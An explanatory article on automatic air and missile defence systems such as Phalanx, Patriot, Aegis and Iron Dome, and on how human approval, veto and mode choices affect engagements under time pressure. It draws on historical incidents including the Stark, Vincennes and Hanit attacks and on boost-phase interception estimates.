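# Human oversight of automatic air and missile defence under time pressure and attack

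## What automatic defensive systems are and where people fit in

An automatic defensive engagement system is a weapon that can detect, classify and fire at an incoming missile, shell, drone or aircraft by itself, once people have switched on its automatic mode. Armed forces use these systems to protect ships, bases, vehicles and towns against attacks that leave seconds, or at most minutes, to respond. Some systems need a person to approve every shot, others fire on their own while the crew watches and can stop them, and many can work either way.

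Modern automatic defensive systems grew out of a naval problem. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying anti-ship missiles. At the time, designers of air defences were mainly concerned with fighter aircraft. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence systems by two international relations researchers, links a wave of new short-range weapons to the worry that existing defences reacted too slowly to such missiles. The Soviet AK-630M, the French Crotale and the American Phalanx all entered service between 1978 and 1980, and navies and armies still use modernised versions of them.

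### The main kinds

The systems differ mostly in what they protect and how near the threat gets before they fire. Close-in weapons guard a single ship or base at short range. The best known is Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file, it is meant to stop missiles and aircraft that have got past the fleet's other defences. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the navy's own news service, describes close-in weapons as a last line of defence whose automated responses are faster than human reactions. A land-based version of Phalanx protects bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs.

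Missile systems reach much farther and protect a group of ships or an area of territory. Aegis, on American cruisers and destroyers, combines a radar that can reportedly track more than a hundred objects with the computers and missiles to engage them. Patriot, its best-known counterpart on land, defends against aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) gives Patriot's maximum range as 150 kilometres. Advertised ranges like this assume a large, steady target at medium or high altitude, and the range against a low, agile target is likely to be much shorter.

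Iron Dome is an Israeli system that defends against rockets, shells and mortar bombs. Its software predicts where each rocket will land, and the system saves its interceptors for rockets heading towards populated areas. This conserves a limited supply, as a battery has three launchers with twenty interceptors each.

Vehicle protection systems engage threats at the shortest range. Trophy, another Israeli design, is mounted on a tank or armoured carrier, detects an incoming anti-tank rocket or missile by radar and fires a burst of projectiles at it a short distance from the hull. Drone interceptors, a newer kind of system, are small missiles or drones that fly out to hit an attacking drone, usually more cheaply than a large air defence missile could. Armed forces layer these weapons where they can, with long-range missiles firing first and close-in weapons engaging whatever gets through.

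### One engagement, step by step

An engagement runs from the decision to fire at an object until the interception succeeds or fails, and much has to happen before that decision. A typical system divides the work between radars, a command module that processes their data, a launcher, and the interceptor, which is the missile or shell fired at the target. Phalanx is a convenient example because it combines all of these in one mount, and because Watts and Bode reproduce its automatic sequence with distances.

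*Detection.* The search radar detects an inbound object at about 10 miles (16 kilometres) without human help. People can add information that radar does not supply, such as a flight plan, a warning from another ship or knowledge of which aircraft are due back.

*Tracking.* The software opens a track, which is a running record of one object's position, speed, course and assigned identity. It also gives the track a priority. On larger systems, operators follow the tracks on a display and can query the identity the computer has assigned.

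*Classification.* The computer then tests the track against stored criteria. It compares speed and path with those of known threats, checks whether the object is inside a zone where the system may fire, and on some systems uses IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio signal to which a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. Phalanx locks its fire-control radar onto a confirmed threat at about 5 miles. People contribute context and the rules of engagement, the orders that set when a force may shoot. Their contribution can be large. In 1988, for example, Aegis could not determine the type of aircraft it was tracking, and Pentagon investigators wrote that this task required human judgement.

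*Decision.* The operating mode matters most at this point because it determines whether the system fires if the operator does nothing. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*, and his description fits many other systems. In semi-automatic mode, the system prepares the shot but fires only if a person authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires at objects that meet its criteria unless a person stops it.

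Phalanx opens fire at about 2 miles, or at whatever range its software calculates to be best, and keeps firing until it has destroyed or disabled the target. A person can order it to cease fire but cannot stop rounds already in the air. With some missile systems, such as Patriot, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

In the assessment stage, the machine checks whether the target has been destroyed, then switches to the next threat or stops firing, and keeps searching. The crew reload the drum when they can. They may also have to work out what the gun hit and decide whether to leave the system in its current mode.

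### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on these weapons describe the operator's position relative to a control loop. Operators are *in the loop* when the system needs their approval for each shot, *on the loop* when they watch the system and can stop it, and *out of the loop* when no one can step in. The operator is therefore in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

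Sources use "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently, which can mislead readers. Bode and Watts adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and reserve "in the loop" for the top two levels, where a person either deliberates about a specific target or picks one from a list that a program suggests. They use "on the loop" when the program picks the target and a person must approve it or has only a limited time to veto it. They argue that when a system runs at machine speed, a required approval can in practice become a veto. Other authors would still call the operator who must approve "in the loop", because nothing happens without the approval. Both terms can therefore describe the same equipment, and the disagreement is over how much control a hurried approval gives the operator, which depends on the time and information the operator has.

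### How common automatic functions are

The most detailed public survey is the Watts and Bode catalogue. It covers 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 close-in weapons, 11 area defence systems and 6 systems against ballistic missiles. Nine of the 11 close-in weapons can reportedly run the whole cycle from detection to firing without human action. Of the other two, the British Rapier has an operator who tracks the target and fires. There is little public information about how the Chinese Type 730 works, although Watts and Bode expect it to resemble the rest.

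Where they could, the two researchers also recorded how many targets a system can handle at once and its response time, which they define as the time from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode.

| System | Kind | Reported response time | Reported capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kashtan-M (Russia) | Close-in | 3–6 seconds | Engages 6 |
| MANTIS (Germany) | Close-in | 4–5 seconds | No public figure |
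| Pantsir-S1 (Russia) | Close-in | 4–6 seconds | Tracks 20, engages 4 |
| Goalkeeper (Netherlands) | Close-in | 5–6 seconds | Tracks 30 |
| Crotale NG (France) | Close-in | 6 seconds | Tracks 8 |
| Phalanx (United States) | Close-in | No public figure | Processes 6 |
| Buk-M2 (Russia) | Area | 10–12 seconds | Engages 24 |
| HQ-9 (China) | Area | About 15 seconds | Tracks 100 |
| Patriot (United States) | Area | No exact figure | Tracks 100, guides 9 missiles |

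These figures describe machines under favourable conditions, and much of the evidence behind them is weak. Watts and Bode worked from open sources: manufacturers' marketing, defence ministry fact sheets, think-tank reports, the trade press and databases. They did not observe the systems in tests or in use. Manufacturers have reason to emphasise automation when selling a product and to play it down before a United Nations committee, and neither they nor ministries are likely to publish failed tests. The word "autonomous" can also mislead, since in some brochures it means only that a launcher can work without a link to other radars. Watts and Bode found almost nothing on automation for several systems, including the Swedish BAMSE, the South Korean KM-SAM and the HQ-9.

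Bode and Watts also chose their systems deliberately, to cover the main producing countries and systems involved in well-known airliner shootdowns, so nine out of eleven is not a rate for all close-in weapons. They left out vehicle protection systems to keep the survey focused. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose dataset covers more systems in less detail, counts 56 types of air defence system and 89 states that operate them.

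The catalogue is good evidence that the capability to fire automatically is widespread and decades old, but its largest gap is that it provides little evidence of how often crews switch that capability on. A system that can fire automatically may spend most of its service life in a mode where it cannot, and the rules of engagement that determine the mode are seldom public.

### Decisions before the attack

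People exercise much of their control over these weapons before any target appears. They decide whether the system will run in semi-automatic or automatic mode, which area it will defend, and which combinations of speed, height and course will count as a threat. Staff enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft, which the system uses to work out the zones where it may engage. Commanders can also limit how long the system stays in automatic mode, restrict the types of target, or declare an exclusion zone and warn others to keep out.

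The German MANTIS, a gun system that defends bases, shows how far automation can go. Its operators assess the air situation and decide whether to activate it. It then detects and engages targets without further human action, though the operators can shut it down quickly if it picks a wrong target or the situation changes. The operators therefore do nearly all their deliberating before they activate it. Iron Dome's choice of which rockets to intercept also depends on decisions people made in advance, because its computer can ignore rockets headed for empty fields only if they have told it which places to defend.

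Observers disagree about how much human control these earlier decisions provide. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, judged that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to remain under adequate human control. It cited their tight parameters, their fairly controlled surroundings, their use against munitions rather than people, and the operator's chance to override them. Bode and Watts reply that parameters set by people can still produce unpredictable results, and that supervision at the moment of firing is the decisive element. The campaign's case is strongest for a gun on a ship in empty waters and weakens as friendly and civilian aircraft enter the zone, because the people who set the criteria then have to foresee many more situations.

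### The two errors

An automatic defensive system can fail in two ways. A false engagement is a shot at something that is not an attacker, such as an airliner, a friendly aircraft or a radar ghost. A missed engagement is a failure to fire at a real attacker. Either can kill many people, and measures that reduce one tend to increase the other.

Whatever criteria the system or its crew apply, some harmless objects will meet them and some attackers will not, because the two can behave alike. An airliner may climb out of an airfield that fighters also use, and a damaged friendly aircraft may return fast, low and out of radio contact. Suppose, as an invented example, that a defence detects 1,000 objects, 10 of which are attackers. With loose criteria, it fires at 9 of the attackers and at 1% of the 990 harmless objects, or about ten. More than half of its engagements are then false, even though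 the criteria correctly rule out 99% of harmless objects. Tighter criteria might reduce the false engagements to one, but if only 7 attackers now meet them, three get through instead of one.

Two events in the Persian Gulf show how rules of engagement affect human decisions to fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the American frigate *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. The frigate's crew had observed the aircraft for an hour, and its captain had decided not to engage. The United States then loosened its rules of engagement in the region. In July 1988 the Aegis-equipped cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which its crew had mistaken for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and killed all 290 people on board. The looser rules had made it easier for a captain in doubt to shoot, but they do not fully explain the shootdown. Bode and Watts also point to a misread altitude, combat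 stress and the crew's lack of experience with Aegis in battle, and the frigate *Sides*, with the same radar data in the same waters, did not fire.

The setting determines whether a commander should worry more about shooting at the wrong target or missing a real threat. Hawley contrasts Patriot with Safeguard, a 1970s American system for defending against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant for a nuclear war at the edge of space, where a wrong shot mattered little compared with a missed warhead. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in cluttered airspace where misidentification is much more likely.

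Requiring a person's approval for each shot usually leads to fewer false engagements and more missed ones, but it guarantees neither. In 1996 a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yuugiri* shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target. A review board concluded that the gun had been in manual control and that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early. Better sensors can reduce both kinds of error at once. Waiting can too, because a longer track reveals more about what an object is, but it also lets a real attacker get closer.

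## How much time there is to decide

How long a crew can afford to wait depends on how far away they first detect an attacker, how fast it is moving and how much time their own equipment needs. The decision window is the time left for human judgement once those machine delays have been subtracted. For a missile flying straight at the defender, the calculation is:

*decision window = (detection range − intercept range) ÷ threat speed − time to form a track − interceptor's flight time*

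The first part of the formula is the time the missile takes to fly from where it is detected to where the defender intends to hit it. A crew can gain a few seconds by letting the missile come closer, but they may then have no time for another shot if the first misses, and wreckage from a missile destroyed very near a ship can still strike it.

### A worked example

Against low-flying missiles, the detection range often depends more on the curve of the Earth than on the power of the radar. A missile a few metres above the sea stays below the horizon until it is quite close. Engineers estimate the distance at which it appears with a standard approximation, which takes heights in metres and gives a result in kilometres:

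*radar horizon ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height)*

The constant allows for the atmosphere, which bends radar waves slightly downwards and so extends the horizon a little beyond the visible one.

In an illustrative case, a ship's radar antenna is 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres and a speed of 300 metres per second. The radar horizon is then about 27.6 kilometres. If the defender wants to hit the missile 5 kilometres from the ship, the missile must travel 22.6 kilometres from the horizon to that point, which takes about 75 seconds. Forming a track takes 8 seconds, and an interceptor flying at 900 metres per second needs 5.6 seconds to travel 5 kilometres. That leaves about 62 seconds for a decision.

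A missile flying at 900 metres per second covers the same 22.6 kilometres in about 25 seconds. Tracking and the interceptor's flight still take 13.6 seconds, which leaves 11.5 seconds to decide. Because those 13.6 seconds are fixed, tripling the missile's speed cuts the time to decide to less than a fifth.

These results are upper limits because they assume the radar detects the missile as soon as it clears the horizon, the weapon is ready to fire and someone is at the console.

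### What lengthens or shortens the window

Changing one value at a time shows which measures help most. For the second shot, the table assumes that the crew need 3 seconds to see that the first interceptor has missed, and that the system then fires again without a new human decision.

| Illustrative case | Window, 300 m/s missile | Window, 900 m/s missile |
|---|---|---|
| Example above | 62 s | 11.5 s |
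| Missile flies at 2 m instead of 5 m | 51 s | 8 s |
| Antenna at 40 m instead of 20 m | 87 s | 20 s |
| Another radar supplies detection at 100 km | 303 s | 92 s |
| Time kept for a second shot | 50 s | None (5.5 s short) |

Earlier warning makes by far the largest difference. An aircraft or a distant ship can detect a low missile long before it rises above the defender's horizon. Against the fast missile, this lengthens the window from 11.5 seconds to a minute and a half. The gain depends on a working data link and a track good enough for the defender to act on.

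Keeping time for a second shot shortens the time to decide, because the first interception must happen farther out. Against the slow missile, it does so by about 12 seconds. Against the fast one, there is no time for a second shot even if the system fires the first interceptor automatically. The defender could instead fire two interceptors together, which takes no extra time but uses twice the ammunition and sends two interceptors at a friendly aircraft if the identification is wrong.

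When several missiles attack at once, an operator has less time to judge each one. If four fast missiles appear together, one operator who judges them in turn has about 3 seconds for each, and attackers can time their missiles to cause this. The number of targets multiplied by the time spent on each cannot exceed the window. An operator who needs 10 seconds per target could therefore deal with six of the slow missiles or one of the fast ones. A rule that required 20 seconds of review for each shot would leave time for three slow missiles and would rule out manual defence against even a single fast one.

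### Ships that did not fire in time

Crews can also run out of time before anyone has a decision to make. On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands war, two Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the British fleet. One hit the destroyer HMS *Sheffield* and killed 20 people. The board of inquiry's full report was secret for 35 years. Reporting on it for *The Guardian* after it was declassified, Cobain (2017) wrote that officers were "mesmerised" by the sight of the incoming missiles and did not raise the alarm. The officer in charge of air defence was having coffee in the wardroom and his assistant had also left the operations room, according to extracts reproduced by the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island. The ship's own transmission to another vessel was blanking out a radar that could have detected the attacking aircraft. According to the UK Defence Journal's *Peace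 and the Royal Navy*, the board believed that quick and correct reactions might have changed the outcome.

The record is more exact for the attack on the *Stark* on 17 May 1987, in which the two Iraqi missiles were also Exocets. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with many passages blacked out. A surveillance aircraft had been reporting the Iraqi Mirage for about an hour when the ship's own radar detected it at about 20:58. At 21:03 a radar operator asked to send a radio warning, and the tactical action officer, who was in charge of the watch in the operations room, told him to wait. The Mirage turned towards the ship at 21:05, but nobody in the room noticed. It fired at about 21:07 and again a minute later, and the first missile hit at 21:09.

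The crew therefore had about eleven minutes to decide after their own radar contact, four after the turn and two after the first launch. The captain knew that an Iraqi aircraft was approaching, but nobody told him that his ship had it on radar, and he was in his cabin when the first missile struck. Accounts in which he decided to hold fire do not fit this record.

The *Stark*'s crew spent much of the available time getting ready. The operator responsible for the Phalanx gun had gone to the toilet at about 20:50, and the weapons control position was empty. A sailor had to go on deck to arm the launchers for chaff, a cloud of reflective material that can draw a missile away, and this took about 45 seconds. If a crew in the slow-missile example had to do the same, and could not decide while doing it, they would have only 17 of the 62 seconds left to decide. A lookout's warning of an inbound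 missile reached the bridge but not the tactical action officer, and the *Stark* never fired a weapon.

The captain, Glenn Brindel, said he normally kept the Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* (1987). *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, from the same newspaper, reports that he also said there had been no time to switch modes. According to Sharp's chronology, however, the gun was in stand-by throughout the attack, and neither the tactical action officer nor the technician on watch switched it even to its manual anti-aircraft setting.

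Sharp concluded that the ship's combat system could have defended it without taking the first hit if the crew had used it properly, according to a quotation in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The evidence is less certain for the Phalanx gun. The crew had not test-fired it since 22 March, and it had intermittently failed one of its routine tests. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* (1988) adds that the missiles approached near the edge of the arc the gun could cover. Switching the gun to automatic would have given the ship a better chance, but it is uncertain whether it would have stopped both missiles.

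Three days earlier, another Iraqi Mirage had approached the destroyer USS *Coontz*. At 39 miles the crew asked the pilot to identify himself. While they waited for an answer, they turned the ship so that its weapons could bear on the aircraft, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. A crew can reverse all these steps, so it can prepare early without risking a false engagement. The pilot never turned towards the ship, so the steps were not tested against an attack.

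The Israeli corvette *Hanit* had less time. On 14 July 2006 Hizbullah hit the ship with a missile fired from the Lebanese coast, killing four sailors. The U.S. Naval Institute (2006) places the ship about ten miles offshore. A missile flying at 300 metres per second would cover that distance in about a minute. If the radar detected the missile at launch, the other values from the example would leave at most half a minute for a decision.

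The ship's automatic defence was off that night. The navy first said it had chosen not to activate the system because many Israeli aircraft were flying in the area, Greenberg reported in *Inquiry* (2006). An investigating panel later found that an officer had switched off the Barak anti-missile system an hour before the attack without telling the captain. The navy removed him from his post and barred him from serving on ships, Katz wrote in *Halutz won't oust Navy officers*. The panel also found that intelligence about Hizbullah's missiles had not reached the ships' commanders, according to The Jerusalem Post. When a navy official suggested on the morning of the attack that Hizbullah might have such missiles, senior officers on the ship dismissed the idea.

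The navy's commander, David Ben Bashat, maintained that the strike could not have been prevented. Instruments on two other ships had picked up the missile, but their crews took it for Israeli jets returning from Lebanon. The crews' mistake suggests that an operator on the *Hanit* who had to approve each shot might well have held fire too, but it does not show that the Barak would have failed in automatic mode. In that mode, however, the system might also have fired at returning jets, which the navy considered the greater risk because it did not expect missiles.

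### A last-second interception

On 30 January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its automatic gun, the Phalanx, to shoot down an anti-ship missile that Houthi forces had fired from Yemen. Four American officials told CNN that the missile had come within a mile of the ship, whereas destroyers had intercepted earlier ones at eight miles or more (*US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, 2024). *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives the speed of such missiles as about 1,100 kilometres per hour, or just over 300 metres per second. At that speed, the missile was about 5 seconds from the ship, compared with more than 40 seconds for an interception at eight miles.

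If the gun opened fire at its usual distance of about two miles, it had roughly 10 seconds before impact and used half of them. That was too little time for a deliberate human judgement, so someone must already have enabled the gun to fire by the time the missile came that close.

Little else about the case is public. The official statement by CENTCOM (2024), the American command for the Middle East, mentions neither the Phalanx nor the distance. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that a defence official confirmed both but declined to explain why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile. The interception is good evidence that the gun can work as a last layer of defence. But without knowing what happened with the earlier layers, nobody outside the navy can tell whether slow human decisions were part of the reason the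 gun was needed.

### Whether approval is the bottleneck

Advocates of more automation often say that human approval slows a defence down. Grigoraș and Mușat (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, make this argument about command systems for defence against drones. They divide the process into detection, identification, decision and defeat, and argue that manual work in the last three stages lets swarms get through. Operators have to examine each radar track and then activate a weapon against each hostile one, which Grigoraș and Mușat describe as slow and prone to error. They name the U.S. Army's Forward Area Air Defense command system as one that still works this way.

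Grigoraș and Mușat assert this delay without measuring it. They report no trial, no timings from a command post or a battle, and no comparison of the same attack with and without manual approval. They also claim that automating weapon choice and interception would be "completely free of human error", but people can still make errors when they design the system or set its criteria.

The decision-window formula shows when the claim is likely to be right. Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres per second, a radar detects it at 10 kilometres, and the defender wants to hit it at 2 kilometres. With the same tracking time and interceptor speed as before, about 150 seconds remain to decide. Approving a single shot would hardly delay the defence. The number of drones matters more here than their speed. If 30 such drones arrive together, one operator has 5 seconds for each, and approval may well become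 what limits the defence.

A weapon may take longer to engage a target than the operator takes to approve it. If a gun needs 5 seconds for each target and the operator can approve the next one in 3 seconds while the gun is engaging the current one, approvals after the first add almost no delay. But some close-in guns in the Watts and Bode catalogue reportedly fire within 3 to 6 seconds of detection in automatic mode, so a 10-second approval would take longer than all the other steps from detection to firing combined.

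Grigoraș and Mușat would have people identify each target, with help from software, and would automate the steps that follow. How much time this would save depends on how long operators now spend on each stage. If they approve a shot almost immediately after identifying the object, most of the delay comes from identification and would remain. Time-stamped records of each stage, from manual and automatic runs of the same exercise, would show how much time automation saves.

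### Rockets with their engines burning

The most detailed public estimate of how much a defence loses by giving humans time to decide concerns boost-phase interception, a very different kind of defence. This means hitting a long-range missile while its engines are still burning, before it has given its warhead the speed to reach the target. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on interceptors in orbit that could do this, as part of the programme now called Golden Dome. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, consider such interceptors expensive and easy to circumvent.

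The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) calculates how long an interceptor would have to reach each of two North Korean missiles. It assumes that the engines of the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burn for 289 seconds. Sensors need 45 seconds to detect the launch with confidence, and computers need another 20 to work out where to aim. An interceptor could therefore leave at 65 seconds and would have to hit the missile by 285 seconds, leaving 220 seconds for its flight. The solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds. An interceptor could leave at 45 seconds and would have to hit it by 165 seconds, leaving 120 seconds for its flight.

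None of these figures includes time for a person to decide. Each second of deliberation comes out of the interceptor's flight and shortens its reach, so the defender needs more interceptors in orbit to be sure that one is close enough. The panel calculated how many more a 30-second decision would require:

| Attack | Interceptors with no decision time | Interceptors with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
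| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s in a rapid salvo | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s in a rapid salvo | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Allowing 30 seconds for a decision uses about a seventh of the interceptor's available flight time against the Hwasong-15 and a quarter against the Hwasong-18. The area an interceptor can cover also shrinks roughly with the square of its reach, so the constellation needed to stop a single Hwasong-18 more than doubles. Each second of decision time adds about 67 interceptors on average.

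The results depend on models of the two missiles. The American Physical Society (2025) adapted its model of the Hwasong-18 from a generic solid-fuelled missile in a 2003 study, according to its technical supplement. The estimates also favour the defence by assuming that every interceptor works and that the attacker uses no countermeasures, and by leaving cities in Alaska and the northern United States undefended. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but decision time raises them sharply because the burn is short, and this does not depend on any one missile's details.

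Frederick Lamb, who chaired the study, makes a similar case about Russian and other missiles in *The "Golden Dome"* (Lamb, 2026). He estimates that a defence would usually need at least 30 seconds beyond the earliest automatic shot to establish that a rocket is a long-range missile on an attack course. He warns that having so little time raises the risk of firing by mistake. The panel also lists checks that would take even longer, such as ruling out a decoy launch or correcting an operating error.

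Even with automation, interceptors on land, ships or aircraft may not be able to stop a missile in time. The panel modelled a Hwasong-18 launched from the north-west or north-centre of North Korea. It found no possible base from which even a very fast interceptor, fired with no decision time, could stop the missile from reaching Boston.

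## How control is divided between the machine and the crew

A crew with only seconds to decide may not do so, and what happens then depends on choices people made earlier. People can influence an engagement at six points, from storing criteria in advance to ordering an interceptor to abort in flight. Each point has a default, the result if nobody acts.

| Means of control | When people use it | If nobody acts |
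|---|---|---|
| Firing criteria and defended zones | Before the attack | The stored settings stay in force |
| Choice of mode | Before the attack, sometimes during it | The system stays in its current mode |
| Launcher readiness | Before or during the attack | A launcher on standby cannot fire; a ready one can |
| Approval of a shot | In semi-automatic mode, when the system proposes a target | The system does not fire |
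| Veto | In automatic mode, before the system fires | The system fires |
| Abort in flight | After launch, on some missile systems | The interceptor flies on |

### Before a target appears

Firing criteria and defended zones affect every later decision, because the system fires in automatic mode, or proposes firing in semi-automatic mode, only at objects that meet them. If staff forget to enter a new airline route, the system keeps using the old routes in both modes. If the criteria are too narrow, a real attacker may not meet them. The system then neither fires nor proposes firing, so the crew can prevent a missed engagement only if someone notices the object on the display.

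People can at least write these criteria without time pressure. In 2026 the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the U.S. Military Academy, published a proposal to make the conditions for preapproved engagement logic explicit, testable and reviewable before anyone uses the weapon. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer on automated air defence, lists five tasks that the engineer Thomas Sheridan gives to the supervisor of an automated system: planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from experience. Only monitoring and intervening have to happen during an attack.

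The choice of mode sets the default for every shot that follows. Hawley and colleagues describe a switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode as "trading control", in which the crew hand a task to the computer and can later take it back. Under "shared control", people and the computer handle different parts of the work at the same time. The main difficulty in trading control is knowing when to do it. An operator who waits until missiles are approaching must use some of the time left to decide on making the switch, and the captain of the *Stark* said that he had no time to do so.

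A Patriot battery can stay in automatic mode without firing while its launchers are on standby, so commanders can take a second look at a track. This carries a risk, because an order to bring launchers to ready only prepares a shot in semi-automatic mode but lets the system fire at once in automatic mode. Hawley attributes one of Patriot's two friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003 partly to an officer who gave that order intending only to prepare.

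### Approval, veto and abort

In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire unless an operator approves the shot. It holds fire whether the operator has judged the object harmless or is hesitating, distracted or busy with another target. The approval may also have to come from someone outside the crew. After the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot units needed the U.S. Air Force's authorisation for every shot, and Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. If the radio link to a distant commander fails, the battery cannot fire in this mode.

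In automatic mode, the system fires unless a supervisor vetoes the shot. A supervisor who loses contact with the system can no longer veto a shot, but the system can still fire. Even with a working link, the supervisor has to veto within the system's response time, which is reportedly only a few seconds for some close-in guns.

The default therefore determines which error an overloaded crew will make. Suppose nine attackers and one friendly aircraft approach together. The operator has time to judge only five of the ten, all attackers, and judges them correctly. In semi-automatic mode, the other four attackers get through and the friendly aircraft survives. In automatic mode, the system fires at all nine attackers, and also at the friendly aircraft if it meets the criteria.

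If a system allows it, the crew have a last chance to correct a false engagement by aborting the interceptor during its flight. At the 900 metres per second assumed in the earlier examples, an interceptor takes 5.6 seconds to travel 5 kilometres and 56 seconds to travel 50 kilometres. The crew also need a reason to change their minds, such as a late radio call from a pilot. If they abort and the object turns out to be an attacker, they have lost an interceptor and the seconds it spent in flight.

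### Patriot's inheritance from Safeguard

Earlier American air defences kept much of their computer logic in a separate command system that could recommend which unit should fire at each threat. Patriot's designers built such logic into the weapon. According to Hawley, Patriot's semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than its predecessor, Hawk, but its automatic mode was a much larger change. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told him that the designers had adapted the automatic mode's algorithms from Safeguard, the anti-missile system built for nuclear war. Safeguard's operators gave permission to begin, and the computer then controlled most of the battle.

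This account of Patriot's origins depends on one remembered conversation, and Hawley cites no design document for it. He had better evidence about how automatic mode worked, because he took part in studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984. The crew could stop a shot, but he calls automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" with few "decision leverage points", meaning places where operators can influence the engagement logic while it runs.

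By 2003 Patriot's automation may have been somewhat more selective than "all-or-none" suggests. Hawley himself mentions batteries in an automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which implies that crews could automate the defence against one type of target but not others.

Hawley's early work suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. Its algorithms were "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use the mode. The designers had included it because the Safeguard logic was available and a mostly automatic defence might be useful in some Cold War situations.

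Practice changed once Patriot had to stop ballistic missiles. Upgrades from 1988 onwards gave it a limited ability to do so, and crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley accepts that such engagements are too complex and too fast for a person to take part in each step, and he thinks near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary in a saturation attack by ballistic missiles. A crew who trust the machine too little in such an attack may keep it from firing and let missiles through. But Hawley objects to the Army's reliance on Safeguard's logic in crowded airspace.

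Another 2026 article for the Modern War Institute recommends setting an AI system's authority according to the stakes of each action instead of by "a single global switch". The system could act, hold, abort or hand the decision to a person, which it would do when there was less reason to trust its inputs. In air defence, this might mean firing automatically at a ballistic missile but holding fire on an aircraft near an airline route. The designers would still have to decide what the system does if the person does not answer in time.

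### Aegis and its standing rules

Crews automate Aegis through "doctrines", standing rules for how the computer handles objects that meet set conditions. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes five of these doctrines and compares them with Patriot's modes.

Crews can activate the three identification doctrines separately or together. The IFF doctrine automatically queries the transponders of aircraft in a chosen area. The identification doctrine uses each track's position, speed, course and transponder reply to label it, for example as friend, unknown or hostile. Drop-Track removes tracks from the display if they match the criteria for false tracks, such as weather clutter.

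There are also two doctrines for firing. Under Auto SM, named after the Standard Missile, the system picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew, who must engage them manually. Under Auto-Special, it fires by itself at threats that meet set parameters unless a person halts the engagement. A mistake in Drop-Track could be harder to catch than a mistake in either firing doctrine, because a real attacker that resembled clutter would disappear from the display before the crew could approve or veto an engagement.

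Patriot has equivalents for most of these functions. Its crews can identify tracks themselves or use an automatic identification mode. Its semi-automatic and automatic engagement modes correspond to Auto SM and Auto-Special on Aegis. Kahn and colleagues therefore treat Aegis and Patriot as very similar systems that two organisations use differently.

In 2002, official Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Army reasoned that users have very little time to decide when facing ballistic missiles. Critics said its training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. In the Navy, several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do this manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. The Navy warned crews in a 1991 training manual that their IFF equipment might be faulty. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army biased its crews towards trusting the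 machine, while the Navy favoured human decisions.

### Organisation or design

Aegis and Patriot differ in their equipment and tasks as well as in how their crews are organised, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of organisation. Aegis crews can activate three identification rules separately, whereas Patriot has a single automatic mode, and Hawley found that Patriot gave operators few ways to influence an automatic engagement. Some of the contrast between the crews may therefore come from the design of the systems. Patriot also had to stop ballistic missiles in 2003, which gave the Army a reason to prefer automatic mode.

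The comparison relies on old documents. Kahn and colleagues took their description of Patriot's modes from a 1987 Army manual. For Aegis, they used the 1991 training manual and a 2003 postgraduate thesis that simulated a cruiser's operations room. Both services may have changed their software and procedures since then.

There are also too few accidents to show that one approach is safer. Kahn and colleagues count three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot in 2003, but in one of them friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy system. That leaves two mistaken shootdowns by Patriot, which killed three people, to compare with one by the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes*. Nobody can calculate accident rates from these numbers without knowing how many friendly and civilian aircraft each system tracked.

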